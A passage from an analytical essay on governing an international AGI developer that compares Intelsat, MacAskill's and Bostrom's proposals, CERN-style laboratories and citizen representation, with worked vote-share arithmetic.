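Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had 109 members by 1983. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, began only in the early 1970s and stayed small.

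Part of that speed came from the American head start, since COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the 1964 agreements. An AI developer that began with neither a frontier model nor a member willing to hand one over would probably not move as fast.

The United States gained the most from Intelsat. It held a majority of the votes while members chose the basic design, and it got the geostationary satellites it wanted, which stay above one point on the ground. American media also reached much of the developing world. European countries gained access to technology they could not yet build, and some say in how Intelsat ran it.

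Poorer countries had no part in the founding negotiations, but they benefited from two decisions. One was to use geostationary satellites, which needed simpler ground stations. The other was to require Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition later pushed prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. An AI developer could adopt the equal-price rule under any voting system, though the same price is a heavier burden for a poorer user.

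Competition eventually ended the arrangement. Regional satellite systems appeared in the 1980s, the United States allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat from 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. With the Cold War over, the United States also had much less interest in winning over poorer countries. A US Senate report argued that, in a mature market, no competitor should have the advantage of an intergovernmental structure with privileges and immunities.

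Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its agreement did not bar it from distributing profits to its members, and they already owned valuable stakes, so they had little reason to resist privatization. An intergovernmental body called ITSO still supervises the company's public service obligations, but it does not own the satellites.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress and probably wrong in many details. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise.

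The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because chipmaking depends on their companies. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy shares.

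| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it agrees not to train frontier models outside the project and does not attack the members. Half of the reserved 10% is split equally among these countries, and the other half in proportion to population. Countries that refuse these terms lose all AI-related trade. The organisation would therefore be a regulator with a monopoly. It would be a developer only in a loose sense, because it would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the training.

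A simple majority of votes decides most matters. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include the main limits on the model specification, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly because it would probably refuse to join on weaker terms. It would probably dominate AI without the project anyway. In return, the other founders would share the costs, contribute researchers and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build a rival, just as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Keeping the founding group small should make agreement faster, as it did for Intelsat.

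MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Its nine countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. If all 193 UN members were in good standing, India's reserved share would be about 0.9% and Nigeria's about 0.17%. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board, so India would have to buy more than its reserved share to get one.

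The allies' share also looks low by Intelsat's standard. The eight allies in MacAskill's plan would have 15% of the votes, while Intelsat's members other than the United States had 39% in 1964. The United States barely needed those members' technology, but it cannot make frontier chips without Dutch machines, so the allies could probably bargain for more than 15%.

### Testing the arithmetic

With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide every ordinary matter alone. These matters would include the budget, what to train and whether to dismiss the leadership, because none of them is on MacAskill's list of major decisions. The United States could also block every major decision, because these need two-thirds of the votes and the other holders have at most 48%.

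A major decision needs 66.7% of the votes, and the nine founders have 67%, so they could release a model's weights or change its specification without any votes from Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. If one of the smaller founders disagreed, the others might need a few votes from elsewhere.

These figures count one vote for every share, but companies can buy shares and cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone.

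The reserved 10% could make the imbalance worse. The draft treaty attached to the plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. For non-members in good standing it mentions a share of the profits but no votes. The result therefore depends on who buys the 23% and on whether the reserved shares vote:

| Buyers of the 23% | Do the reserved shares vote? | Voting shares per 100 | US share of votes |
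|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

The two rows for companies also describe the organisation's first day, before it has sold any of the 23%. The United States would drop from 67.5% to below two-thirds once other countries had bought slightly more than one of the 23 percentage points. If the reserved shares had no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11.

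Until then, the only check would be the rule that six founders must agree, which would force the United States to persuade five allies. The main proposal includes this rule, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Treaty amendments are also major decisions, so under the draft a country with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone. This looks like an oversight, and adding one sentence would fix it.

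Requiring two-thirds of all equity, including shares without votes, would cause the opposite problem. If neither the reserved shares nor those for sale carried votes, the founders' 67% would be the only votes, and any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could block a major decision. A charter therefore has to state which shares count toward the two-thirds.

MacAskill supplements votes with technical controls. All the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and half of the data centres would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the means of unlocking them, so that six founders would have to cooperate. Encryption protects stored copies better than copies in use, because chips have to read the weights to run a model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted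 version of the plan, concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. A milder alternative would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those.

The plan is meant to be interim, like the 1964 agreements, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which gave the allies good reason to wait for better terms. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the American lead in AI might grow instead. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* raises the possibility that the first project to build superintelligence could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world. A majority that controlled such a project would have little need to renegotiate, so the allies should get the terms they want before they join.

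### American, private and UN-led alternatives

MacAskill compares the plan with a project run by the US government alone, with regulated private companies, and with a project led by the UN. Compared with the American project, the plan should be more legitimate, share more of the benefits and make it harder for one country's leaders to seize power. It would also have more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. The claim that it would make seizing power harder depends heavily on the founders' rule and the kill switches, because the votes alone restrain the United States very little.

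A joint monopoly would have two advantages over regulated companies. It could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it, and governments could help protect the weights from theft. But it also concentrates power and may innovate less. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

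MacAskill accepts that a UN-led project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China. The objections are that it would be less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could be deadlocked in the Security Council. The last objection applies only if the project answers to the Security Council, and an organisation with its own treaty need not. MacAskill's plan also includes a veto, which only the United States would hold.

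China is the bigger difficulty. The plan invites it to join, but not as a founder. Even if China bought all of the 23%, it would have only about 24% of the votes with its reserved share included, but it would need more than a third to block a major decision. It would also have to stop training frontier models of its own. The Soviet Union turned down Intelsat even though it was far behind in communications satellites. China already builds frontier models and has founded its own AI organisation, so it would probably turn down these terms and compete.

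### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, proposes using ordinary companies instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments everywhere could buy their shares. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation and offers it, without strong conviction, as an option to compare with others.

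In one version, the company has three classes of share, all of which receive profits. A Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while the other two classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. With these numbers, though, if 1% of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

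The main argument for the model is that property law already exists and mostly works. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. Bostrom recalls that Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under a wartime agreement that promised full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. However, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including property that foreigners own, so foreign shareholders would at least have a claim in court. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend the company.

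This argument is good on money but weaker on control, because a court can award a fair price for confiscated shares but may not restore a country's influence over the model. Bostrom also acknowledges that the United States can freeze foreign assets in an emergency, and that it might forbid the company to sell its best models abroad. A government could then own a large stake in a model that its people were not allowed to use.

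Bostrom also argues that open shareholding is less unequal than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans owned a national project equally and no one else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures describe extreme inequality, and a national project is easy to improve on. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or a UN-controlled fund could buy shares for them.

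The company would be quicker to set up than an "Intelsat for AGI" and would need no public money. Bostrom grants that an official partnership between governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because the host country would collect most of the company's taxes.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One disliked giving founders and early investors a windfall for work that the reader thought had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules and that governments could still tax very large gains. Another reader argued that whoever runs a company can use it for private ends. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that under this model both the company and the host government can stop a dangerous project. This is a fair point, but the company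 and the government that hold these vetoes would normally be in the same country.

A third reader doubted that the model would work in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom more or less accepted the point, responding that a Chinese company would count as an example only if foreign investors could rely on their rights.

### What a non-profit would have to change

Both models pay returns to investors, so neither is a non-profit. MacAskill's organisation would distribute its profits in proportion to investment, and Bostrom's company would belong to its shareholders. The returns are meant to attract capital, and a non-profit version would have to raise it without offering them.

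A non-profit version of MacAskill's plan would have to replace the equity with contributions that earn no return. Members could still receive votes for contributing, because the non-distribution constraint applies to money, not control. The organisation could also borrow at a fixed rate from lenders with no votes and no claim on a surplus. It would spend any surplus on training, lower prices or free access for people who could not pay. Governments that vote could no longer receive the reserved 10% as a share of profits, but the organisation could provide the same value as access to its models.

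Besides covering dissolution, the charter would have to stop members from turning their stakes into company shares, as Intelsat's members did in 2001.

Raising the money would be much harder. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 500 times the first estimate of Intelsat's cost in today's money. Lenders would want government guarantees or a claim on future sales, and governments would have to explain to voters why they were taking the risk for no financial return.

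Bostrom's company could not be open to investors if it became a non-profit, but a non-profit could control it. Countries could jointly choose the board of a foundation that held all the Class C shares, while investors bought Class A shares for the profits. OpenAI's foundation controls its company in much the same way, except that no country chooses the foundation's board. The countries' foundation would still face the pressures from staff and investors that OpenAI's board faced in 2023 and 2024.

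## Joint laboratories on the model of CERN

Governments pay for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, every year and receive no financial return. A non-profit version of Intelsat would need the same kind of funding. CERN has worked since 1954 and operates the world's most powerful collider, so people who want governments to build AI together often call for a "CERN for AI". They use the phrase for very different plans, some of which have little in common with CERN.

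### How CERN works

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council but has only one vote. One delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Council approves programmes, adopts the budget and appoints a director-general, usually for five years. Most decisions need a simple majority, although delegates try to get close to unanimity.

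CERN's budget needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, while a new programme or the dismissal of a director-general needs two-thirds of all members. Admitting a country takes a unanimous vote, and every member must accept an amendment in writing. Those last two rules are tolerable among 25 countries, but in a developer with 193 members they would let any one country block a new member or a change to the charter.

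Each CERN member must take part in at least one basic programme. It pays only for the programmes it joins, but it usually has no vote on the details of the others. An AI developer could treat its general model as the basic programme and let members decide whether to join others, such as a model for drug discovery.

CERN's Scientific Policy Committee judges the merit of proposed research and advises the Council. The committee elects its members and the Council appoints them for their scientific eminence, without regard to nationality. Some come from countries that do not belong to CERN. The Convention also forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

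CERN bases each member's contribution on its net national income, averaged over three years. For 2026, it expects 1.23 billion Swiss francs from its members. Germany pays 252 million of this and Estonia 2 million, but each has one vote. The 17 members that pay least could pass a budget in the Council by themselves, though they provide only 23% of the money.

CERN's safeguard against this is its Finance Committee, which includes every member and advises the Council before it votes on a budget. Under terms of reference that CERN (2022) adopted, the committee can recommend a budget only if two-thirds of the members voting support it and those supporters provide at least 70% of the contributions of the members present and 51% of all contributions. Abstentions count against the 70%. Germany and Italy together pay 30.08% of contributions in 2026, so they can jointly block a recommendation even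 if every other member attends and supports it. No country can do that alone when all members are present.

The Council then votes without requiring any share of contributions, so it could in principle adopt a budget that the committee had refused to recommend. The cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows the same two stages, with approval requiring 51% of contributions in the committee but only a majority of states in the Council. This looks like a good arrangement for an AI developer because the countries that pay most can force a negotiation, while members with equal votes make the final decision.

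### Who is left out

Israel is the only one of CERN's 25 member states outside Europe. Countries anywhere in the world have been able to apply since 2010, but to join they must meet CERN's criteria, win a unanimous vote and pay a contribution.

Another 11 countries are associate members, which pay a reduced contribution. They may attend the Council except in closed session, but they cannot vote, even though one of them, India, will pay 18.9 million francs in 2026, more than each of 11 full members. CERN also limits the contracts that associates' companies can win, with a ceiling linked to what the country pays. Chile became the newest associate in April 2026 (CERN, 2026). Japan and the United States are observers, China has only a cooperation agreement, and no African country is a member or an associate, according to CERN's *Our Member States*.

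Physicists from countries that are not members of CERN can still take part in its research. More than 600 institutes around the world use its machines. An institute in a non-member country can join an experiment by signing a memorandum and contributing money or equipment. The CERN Convention also requires the organization to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory that copied CERN's membership rules but kept its models secret would treat non-members much worse than CERN does.

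### Four plans for AI

Ho and colleagues proposed their Frontier AI Collaborative in 2023. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), called for a treaty organisation with the sole right to build advanced AI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier work into one civilian project. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out how a European laboratory could work.

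| Plan | Members | Who votes | Who does the research | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Not specified | Mostly existing AI companies | Affordable models and help in using them |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | Not specified | Vetted staff at one secure site, or at fewer than ten | No guaranteed share of the benefits, and limits on buying chips |
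| Brundage's project | The United States, allies and companies, then ideally everyone | Undecided, perhaps including people chosen by lot | Staff from the companies that join | Limited use of the best models, freer use of weaker ones |
| European blueprint | EU and associated European states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Full members, partly according to investment | In-house teams and outside partners | Open weights at first, then licences or paid access |

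### Hire the companies, absorb them or ban them

Anyone who founds an AI laboratory now has to decide what to do about the private companies that already build frontier models. The governments that founded CERN did not face this decision, because no private companies were building frontier accelerators.

Ho and colleagues would have the Collaborative work mostly through AI companies. It could buy access to their models or pay them to build what poorer countries need, much as Gavi, an international vaccine partnership, negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers. The proposal is based on Gavi and the Global Fund, so it only loosely resembles a CERN for AI. Ho and colleagues instead compare CERN to a separate AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI reliable. They warn that this project might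 draw safety researchers away from the companies where the dangerous systems are being built.

Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, proposes that the project absorb the companies gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then go to 3%. Members could also sign promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. The project would start with secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the members pooled. Next it would pool safety research and agree on how to scale up, before combining the members' work on making AI more capable. A large lead over everyone else would let the project slow down when a safety problem appeared.

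The proposal is weakest on what companies would gain by joining. Brundage lists reasons such as prestige and protection from harsher regulation, but leaves open who would own and sell the results. A company with a good chance of winning the race would want to know that before joining. Governments would probably also have to exempt the project from competition law.

MAGIC's signatories would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 arithmetic operations. Cloud providers would enforce the limit, and signatories would restrict chip exports to countries that did not join. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 20 times that amount, so the limit was strict even then. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that it would have to fall as programmers learned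 to do more with less computation.

Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC's monopoly to CERN's exclusive hold on its collider. But CERN has no legal monopoly, and any country that can afford a larger collider may build one. MAGIC would have to shut down existing work at some of the world's most valuable companies, which would require the agreement of at least the United States and China. Most of the difficulty is political, and Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility.

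The European laboratory would compete with the companies by specialising in AI that hospitals, manufacturers and governments can trust. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would provide most of the money up front. The laboratory's research structure is modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency that backs risky projects under independent managers. A programme director would have three months to develop a plan and defend it before experts, then five to seven years to carry it out. Work open enough to share would go to universities and companies across Europe, which would give more countries a reason to pay. Sensitive work, including large models, would stay with in-house teams.

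### Who would decide

The lack of a voting rule matters more for MAGIC than for the Collaborative, because countries unhappy with a monopoly could not go to anyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues say that membership would let smaller states influence how AI develops. Without a vote or something like it, those states would depend on the goodwill of the countries that supplied the chips.

Brundage argues that members can concentrate computers and staff in one project while spreading out the power to direct them. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how models behave and how much risk to accept, and the highest-stakes decisions would need approval from more parties. He warns that a country with a secret AI project of its own might use its vote to delay the joint one until it had caught up, so he suggests that people chosen at random make some of the decisions.

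The European blueprint is much more detailed. A Member Representative Board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve the release of major models. Votes could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, though Petropoulos and colleagues leave the formula to negotiators. Companies could advise but not vote. Two expert boards would report to the members independently of management. One would check that the laboratory kept to its mission, and the other would advise on when to scale up or release a model.

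The board would consist of politicians' representatives, without the second delegate who represents science at CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is political anyway, and that a board which only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. They are probably right about a board that decides on releases. The executive director would run daily operations so that governments could not steer individual projects towards their own industries.

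Two of their proposals would be awkward for a developer meant to represent all countries. Expansion could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members, which would give the founders a lasting privilege similar to that of the Security Council's permanent members. They also recommend a legal form called a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships. It is quick to set up. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But EU law allows such a body to pay surpluses to its members if its governing board agrees, so a non-profit would need a stricter charter. And because the EU creates the body under its own treaty, it could hardly be as accountable to Brazil or Kenya as to EU members.

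An organization designed to move quickly may still be slow in practice. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, short of its hiring target, partly because specialists were hard to find.

### What would reach everyone else

Brundage argues that everybody deserves some of the gains from very advanced AI because everybody bears its risks. People everywhere could use the most capable model remotely within limits, and weaker versions more freely. The project might also place models in secure data centres around the world and release the weights of some models.

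MAGIC's benefits would go to signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as new medicines, which cost very little to share once discovered. Whereas CERN has a duty to publish, MAGIC would guard its research closely. The research would need thorough vetting before researchers elsewhere could see it, even those from signatory countries.

The European blueprint would narrow access as models improved. The laboratory would at first release weights openly. When that became too dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies, and for the riskiest models it would keep the weights and sell access. Countries outside the group of close allies could become partial members, which would pay less and work only on less sensitive projects. This is a sensible safety policy, but the countries with the least influence would mostly get the less important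 models.

Ho and colleagues give priority to poorer countries but are also the most doubtful about how much access would help them. In their view, a cheap model may not do much good in countries that lack training, infrastructure and local businesses that can use AI, and other kinds of aid might do more. They add that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for violent purposes.

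### What the EU has done so far

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed in July 2024 that Europe pool its AI research as CERN does for physics. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, she applied the comparison instead to a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", very large data centres that companies and researchers would share. The plan would provide computing power, the most expensive input to a frontier model, but no common staff or research programme.

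The research side became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates money, data, computing time and training for scientists who stay at their own institutions. It supports research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences. The pilot has €107 million, less than 0.5% of what Petropoulos and colleagues say a laboratory would need.

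Many European researchers want a single centre rather than a virtual institute. CAIRNE, a network of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE, has campaigned since 2018 for a central site where people would work together on shared equipment. A virtual institute is cheaper and avoids a dispute between governments over which country hosts the site, but grants to scattered groups do not provide the single team and very large, centrally managed block of computing power that a frontier model needs.

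### How well the comparison holds

Particle physics is unusually easy for governments to share because its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, cannot be sold. Research at CERN has useful by-products, including the World Wide Web, and AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* counts 27 start-ups and spin-offs that attracted investment between 2008 and 2025, in deals worth up to 2.4 billion francs. But the companies came after the research, and members did not have to agree in advance on who would profit from it, whereas a frontier AI model is both the research result and the product.

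Because high-energy collisions have little military use, the CERN Convention can bar the laboratory from military work, and CERN can publish its findings without helping anyone build weapons. The civilian and military uses of a general AI model are harder to separate, so its developer would have to choose between releasing each new model openly and keeping control of it.

CERN also has no private rivals. A physicist who wants to use the largest collider has to go to Geneva, whereas an AI researcher can leave for a company that pays far more. AI hardware has a much shorter useful life than a collider. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it first ran in 2008, and no one has built a more powerful one since. Petropoulos and colleagues assume that AI chips last about four years. An AI laboratory that took 14 years to build its first machine would be far behind its competitors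 by the time it opened.

Supporters of the comparison can accept all this and still say that CERN teaches something about stable funding and scientific independence. Petropoulos and colleagues take roughly this position. They insist that the research structure cannot copy any existing institution, but they point to a commitment by CERN's members to pay for at least seven years. This slightly overstates the members' commitment, because the Convention ruled out withdrawal only during its own first seven years, up to 1961. A member that gives notice can now leave at the end of the following year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

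A better rule to copy is the one that lets the CERN Council set a minimum period of participation in a programme and a limit on its cost. The Council cannot then change either if any participant votes against the change. An AI developer could use this rule to commit its members to one generation of chips and the training runs that depend on it. Unlike CERN's members, they would still face a new and probably larger bill a few years later.

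Scientific independence is harder to transfer to an AI developer. Governments let physicists choose the experiments partly because the results do not threaten any government. A committee of eminent scientists could similarly decide whether a training method was promising or a safety test was sound. But it would have no special authority over what a model should tell people about religion or their rulers, and member governments would care much more about that than about physics experiments.

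## Representing people as well as governments

A government's vote on what a model should say about religion or politics may not reflect what its people want. The UNPA Campaign's *Introductory questions* points out that UN delegates come from the executive branch, and that usually only the ruling party or coalition chooses them. The campaign wants to add a parliamentary assembly to the UN, partly because people who voted for the opposition have no representatives there.

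Unlike an opposition party, which can win the next election, a small minority may never govern. Most of the world's roughly 30 million Kurds live in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they are a minority in all four countries. Giving those governments more votes would not give the Kurds a vote of their own. The Rohingya are worse off, because Myanmar denies most of them citizenship and no other state represents them.

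Some evidence suggests that governments have different priorities for AI from other groups. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The respondents were not a sample of the public, and a government with few AI specialists has good reason to want training. But a developer would have to choose between these priorities when it set its budget.

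The usual reply is that only governments can commit taxpayers' money, ratify a treaty or order a data centre to shut down. Jianyun Huang, writing in Völkerrechtsblog, cites a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, and it influenced the agenda of a summit in Britain, but no regulation followed. Governments' powers are a good reason to let them decide the budget, but a weaker reason to let them write the model specification on their own, since a developer's staff can change how a model behaves without a new law.

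### An elected world assembly

The best-known remedy is a UN Parliamentary Assembly. The UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* proposes that each country at first either hold direct elections or let its parliament choose delegates from among its members, in proportion to party strength. Later, all countries would hold direct elections. Delegates would vote as individuals, so those from the same country could vote differently.

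Most plans divide the seats by degressive proportionality. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes this as an agreement by larger states to be underrepresented so that smaller ones can be better represented. A larger country never gets fewer seats than a smaller one, but each of its seats represents more people, before rounding to whole seats. In the European Parliament, Germany has 96 seats, or one for about 870,000 people, and Malta has six, or one for about 90,000.

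A simple way to meet both conditions is to give every country the same number of base seats and divide the rest by population. Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament and degressive representation*, discusses a version with four base seats for each of the EU's 27 members and another 612 seats divided by an adjusted population figure. A world assembly of about 800 could give each of the UN's 193 members two seats, which uses up 386, and divide the other 414 by population:

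Seats = 2 + 414 × (country's population / population of all members)

According to the UN's 2024 estimates, India has 1,451 million of the members' roughly 8,100 million people. India would get 2 + 74.2 seats, which rounds to 76.

| Country | Population (millions) | Seats | People per seat (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,451 | 76 | 19.1 |
| United States | 345 | 20 | 17.3 |
| Nigeria | 233 | 14 | 16.6 |
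| Germany | 85 | 6 | 14.1 |
| Lesotho | 2.3 | 2 | 1.2 |

India would have 9.5% of the seats instead of the 18% it would have based on population alone. Like the square-root rule, this is a compromise between giving every country equal votes and giving votes in proportion to population.

A study described in the UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009) compared four models with 675 to 809 seats. All four gave each country at least two seats, so that a national parliament could send someone from the majority and someone from the minority. Between 56.9% and 67.1% of the delegates would have come from electoral democracies. Those majorities are less secure now because V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy. India could have up to 9% of the seats in models of this kind, and losing that share would reduce the smallest majority to less than half.

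Proposals differ on how much power the assembly should have. *World Parliamentary Assembly*, by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, suggests an advisory second chamber alongside the UN General Assembly, while Bummel's *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (2018) would have the two assemblies make world law together. The European Parliament endorsed a UN Parliamentary Assembly in July 2018 (Deplano, *The parliament of the world?*, 2020), but governments have not created one. Campaigners point out that the European Parliament began in 1952 as a consultative body and gained its powers over decades. An AI developer would need to give its assembly real power much sooner, for instance by requiring its approval for the model specification.

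Governments could capture such an assembly through the parliaments that choose its delegates. The UNPA Campaign would forbid governments to appoint or recall delegates and would have delegates vote by secret ballot. These rules would do little for a country whose parliament has no opposition members to send. Secret ballots would also prevent voters in free countries from knowing how their delegates voted. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, checks whether each delegation fairly represents its parliament's political groups. But it generally defers to the parliaments' choices, and a world assembly would need to be stricter.

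### Citizens chosen by lottery

Sortition, or choosing representatives by lottery from the population, can reach people in countries without free elections. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which met online in 2021, was the first attempt to do this for the whole world. Its organisers used NASA data on where people live to draw 100 locations by lottery, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Community groups near each location then recruited people, and the resulting 100 members roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, income, education and views on climate change.

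The members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks listening to experts and talking in groups of four to six. They wrote a declaration, which the organisers took to the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers hoped to influence institutions, encourage citizens to act and demonstrate a new model of governance.

In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), Curato, Chalaye and colleagues evaluated the assembly through 48 interviews, surveys of the members, observation and transcripts. They found that people from very different backgrounds learned about a complicated subject together but expressed a fairly narrow range of opinions. Few members questioned economic growth under capitalism or doubted climate change. The evaluators thought the experts had helped set these limits. Many members saw the facilitators as teachers and each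 other as classmates, and they had little opportunity to challenge the experts, who had recorded their talks in advance. Poor translation, power cuts and bad internet connections made it harder for some members to take part. The assembly attracted attention in Glasgow but struggled to influence the negotiations.

The evaluators were not entirely independent, since Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees and Curato's research centre was a founding partner. They also concentrated on disadvantaged members, so they may have heard more about practical problems than they would have from a random sample. An AI developer should still take the finding about experts seriously, because many of the experts on its models would be its own employees.

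A hundred people are also too few to represent small groups reliably. A simple lottery for 100 places has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of selecting nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future. With 1,000 places, a group of 80 million would almost certainly have someone in the assembly, but a group of eight million would have a 37% chance of being left out.

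People chosen by lottery don't have to please donors or win elections. But whoever writes the question, picks the experts and hires the facilitators can steer them, and a government can threaten those who live under its control. Curato and colleagues recommend giving people more say in setting the agenda. An assembly on AI should also be able to call its own experts.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether an institution acted properly. They are bad at diagnosing a technical failure, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set in advance. This would work well with a safety officer who can withdraw a model at once. Citizens would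 decide beforehand what justified a withdrawal and review the officer's decision later.

*How to Make AI Serve the Public*, by One Project, a group that promotes economic democracy, proposes a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) based on this division of work. Citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery would set goals for AI and decide which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth. A technical body would turn their decisions into standards. GAIA would also hold public stakes in AI companies, and local assemblies would deal with matters such as whether a town should accept a data centre.

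GAIA would regulate and partly own developers instead of training models itself. It would rely mostly on existing governments for enforcement, through chip controls, laws and taxes, so the point that only governments can enforce agreements still applies. One Project says that GAIA could work without China because a few democracies control the supply of advanced chips. That might be enough for a regulator, but an organisation without China could not claim to represent all countries.

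One Project is also too optimistic about what assemblies have achieved. It says that France's citizens' convention on climate produced binding recommendations, but the French government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. An international developer could avoid some of this trouble if its charter required its own staff to carry out the assembly's decisions.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly to help slow the AI race. They argue that companies and governments would all gain from a slower pace, but that each speeds up because it expects the others to. Inspectors could check who was keeping to an agreed pace, but rivals also need a witness they all trust. Landemore and Tang think an assembly independent of companies and governments could help. But it is far from clear that the American and Chinese governments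 would trust such an assembly.

### Seats for peoples

A charter can guarantee a seat to a people that a lottery might leave out. The UNPA Campaign's *How could ordinary citizens play a part* suggests reserving some seats in a parliamentary assembly for Indigenous peoples and minorities, and filling them through a special procedure.

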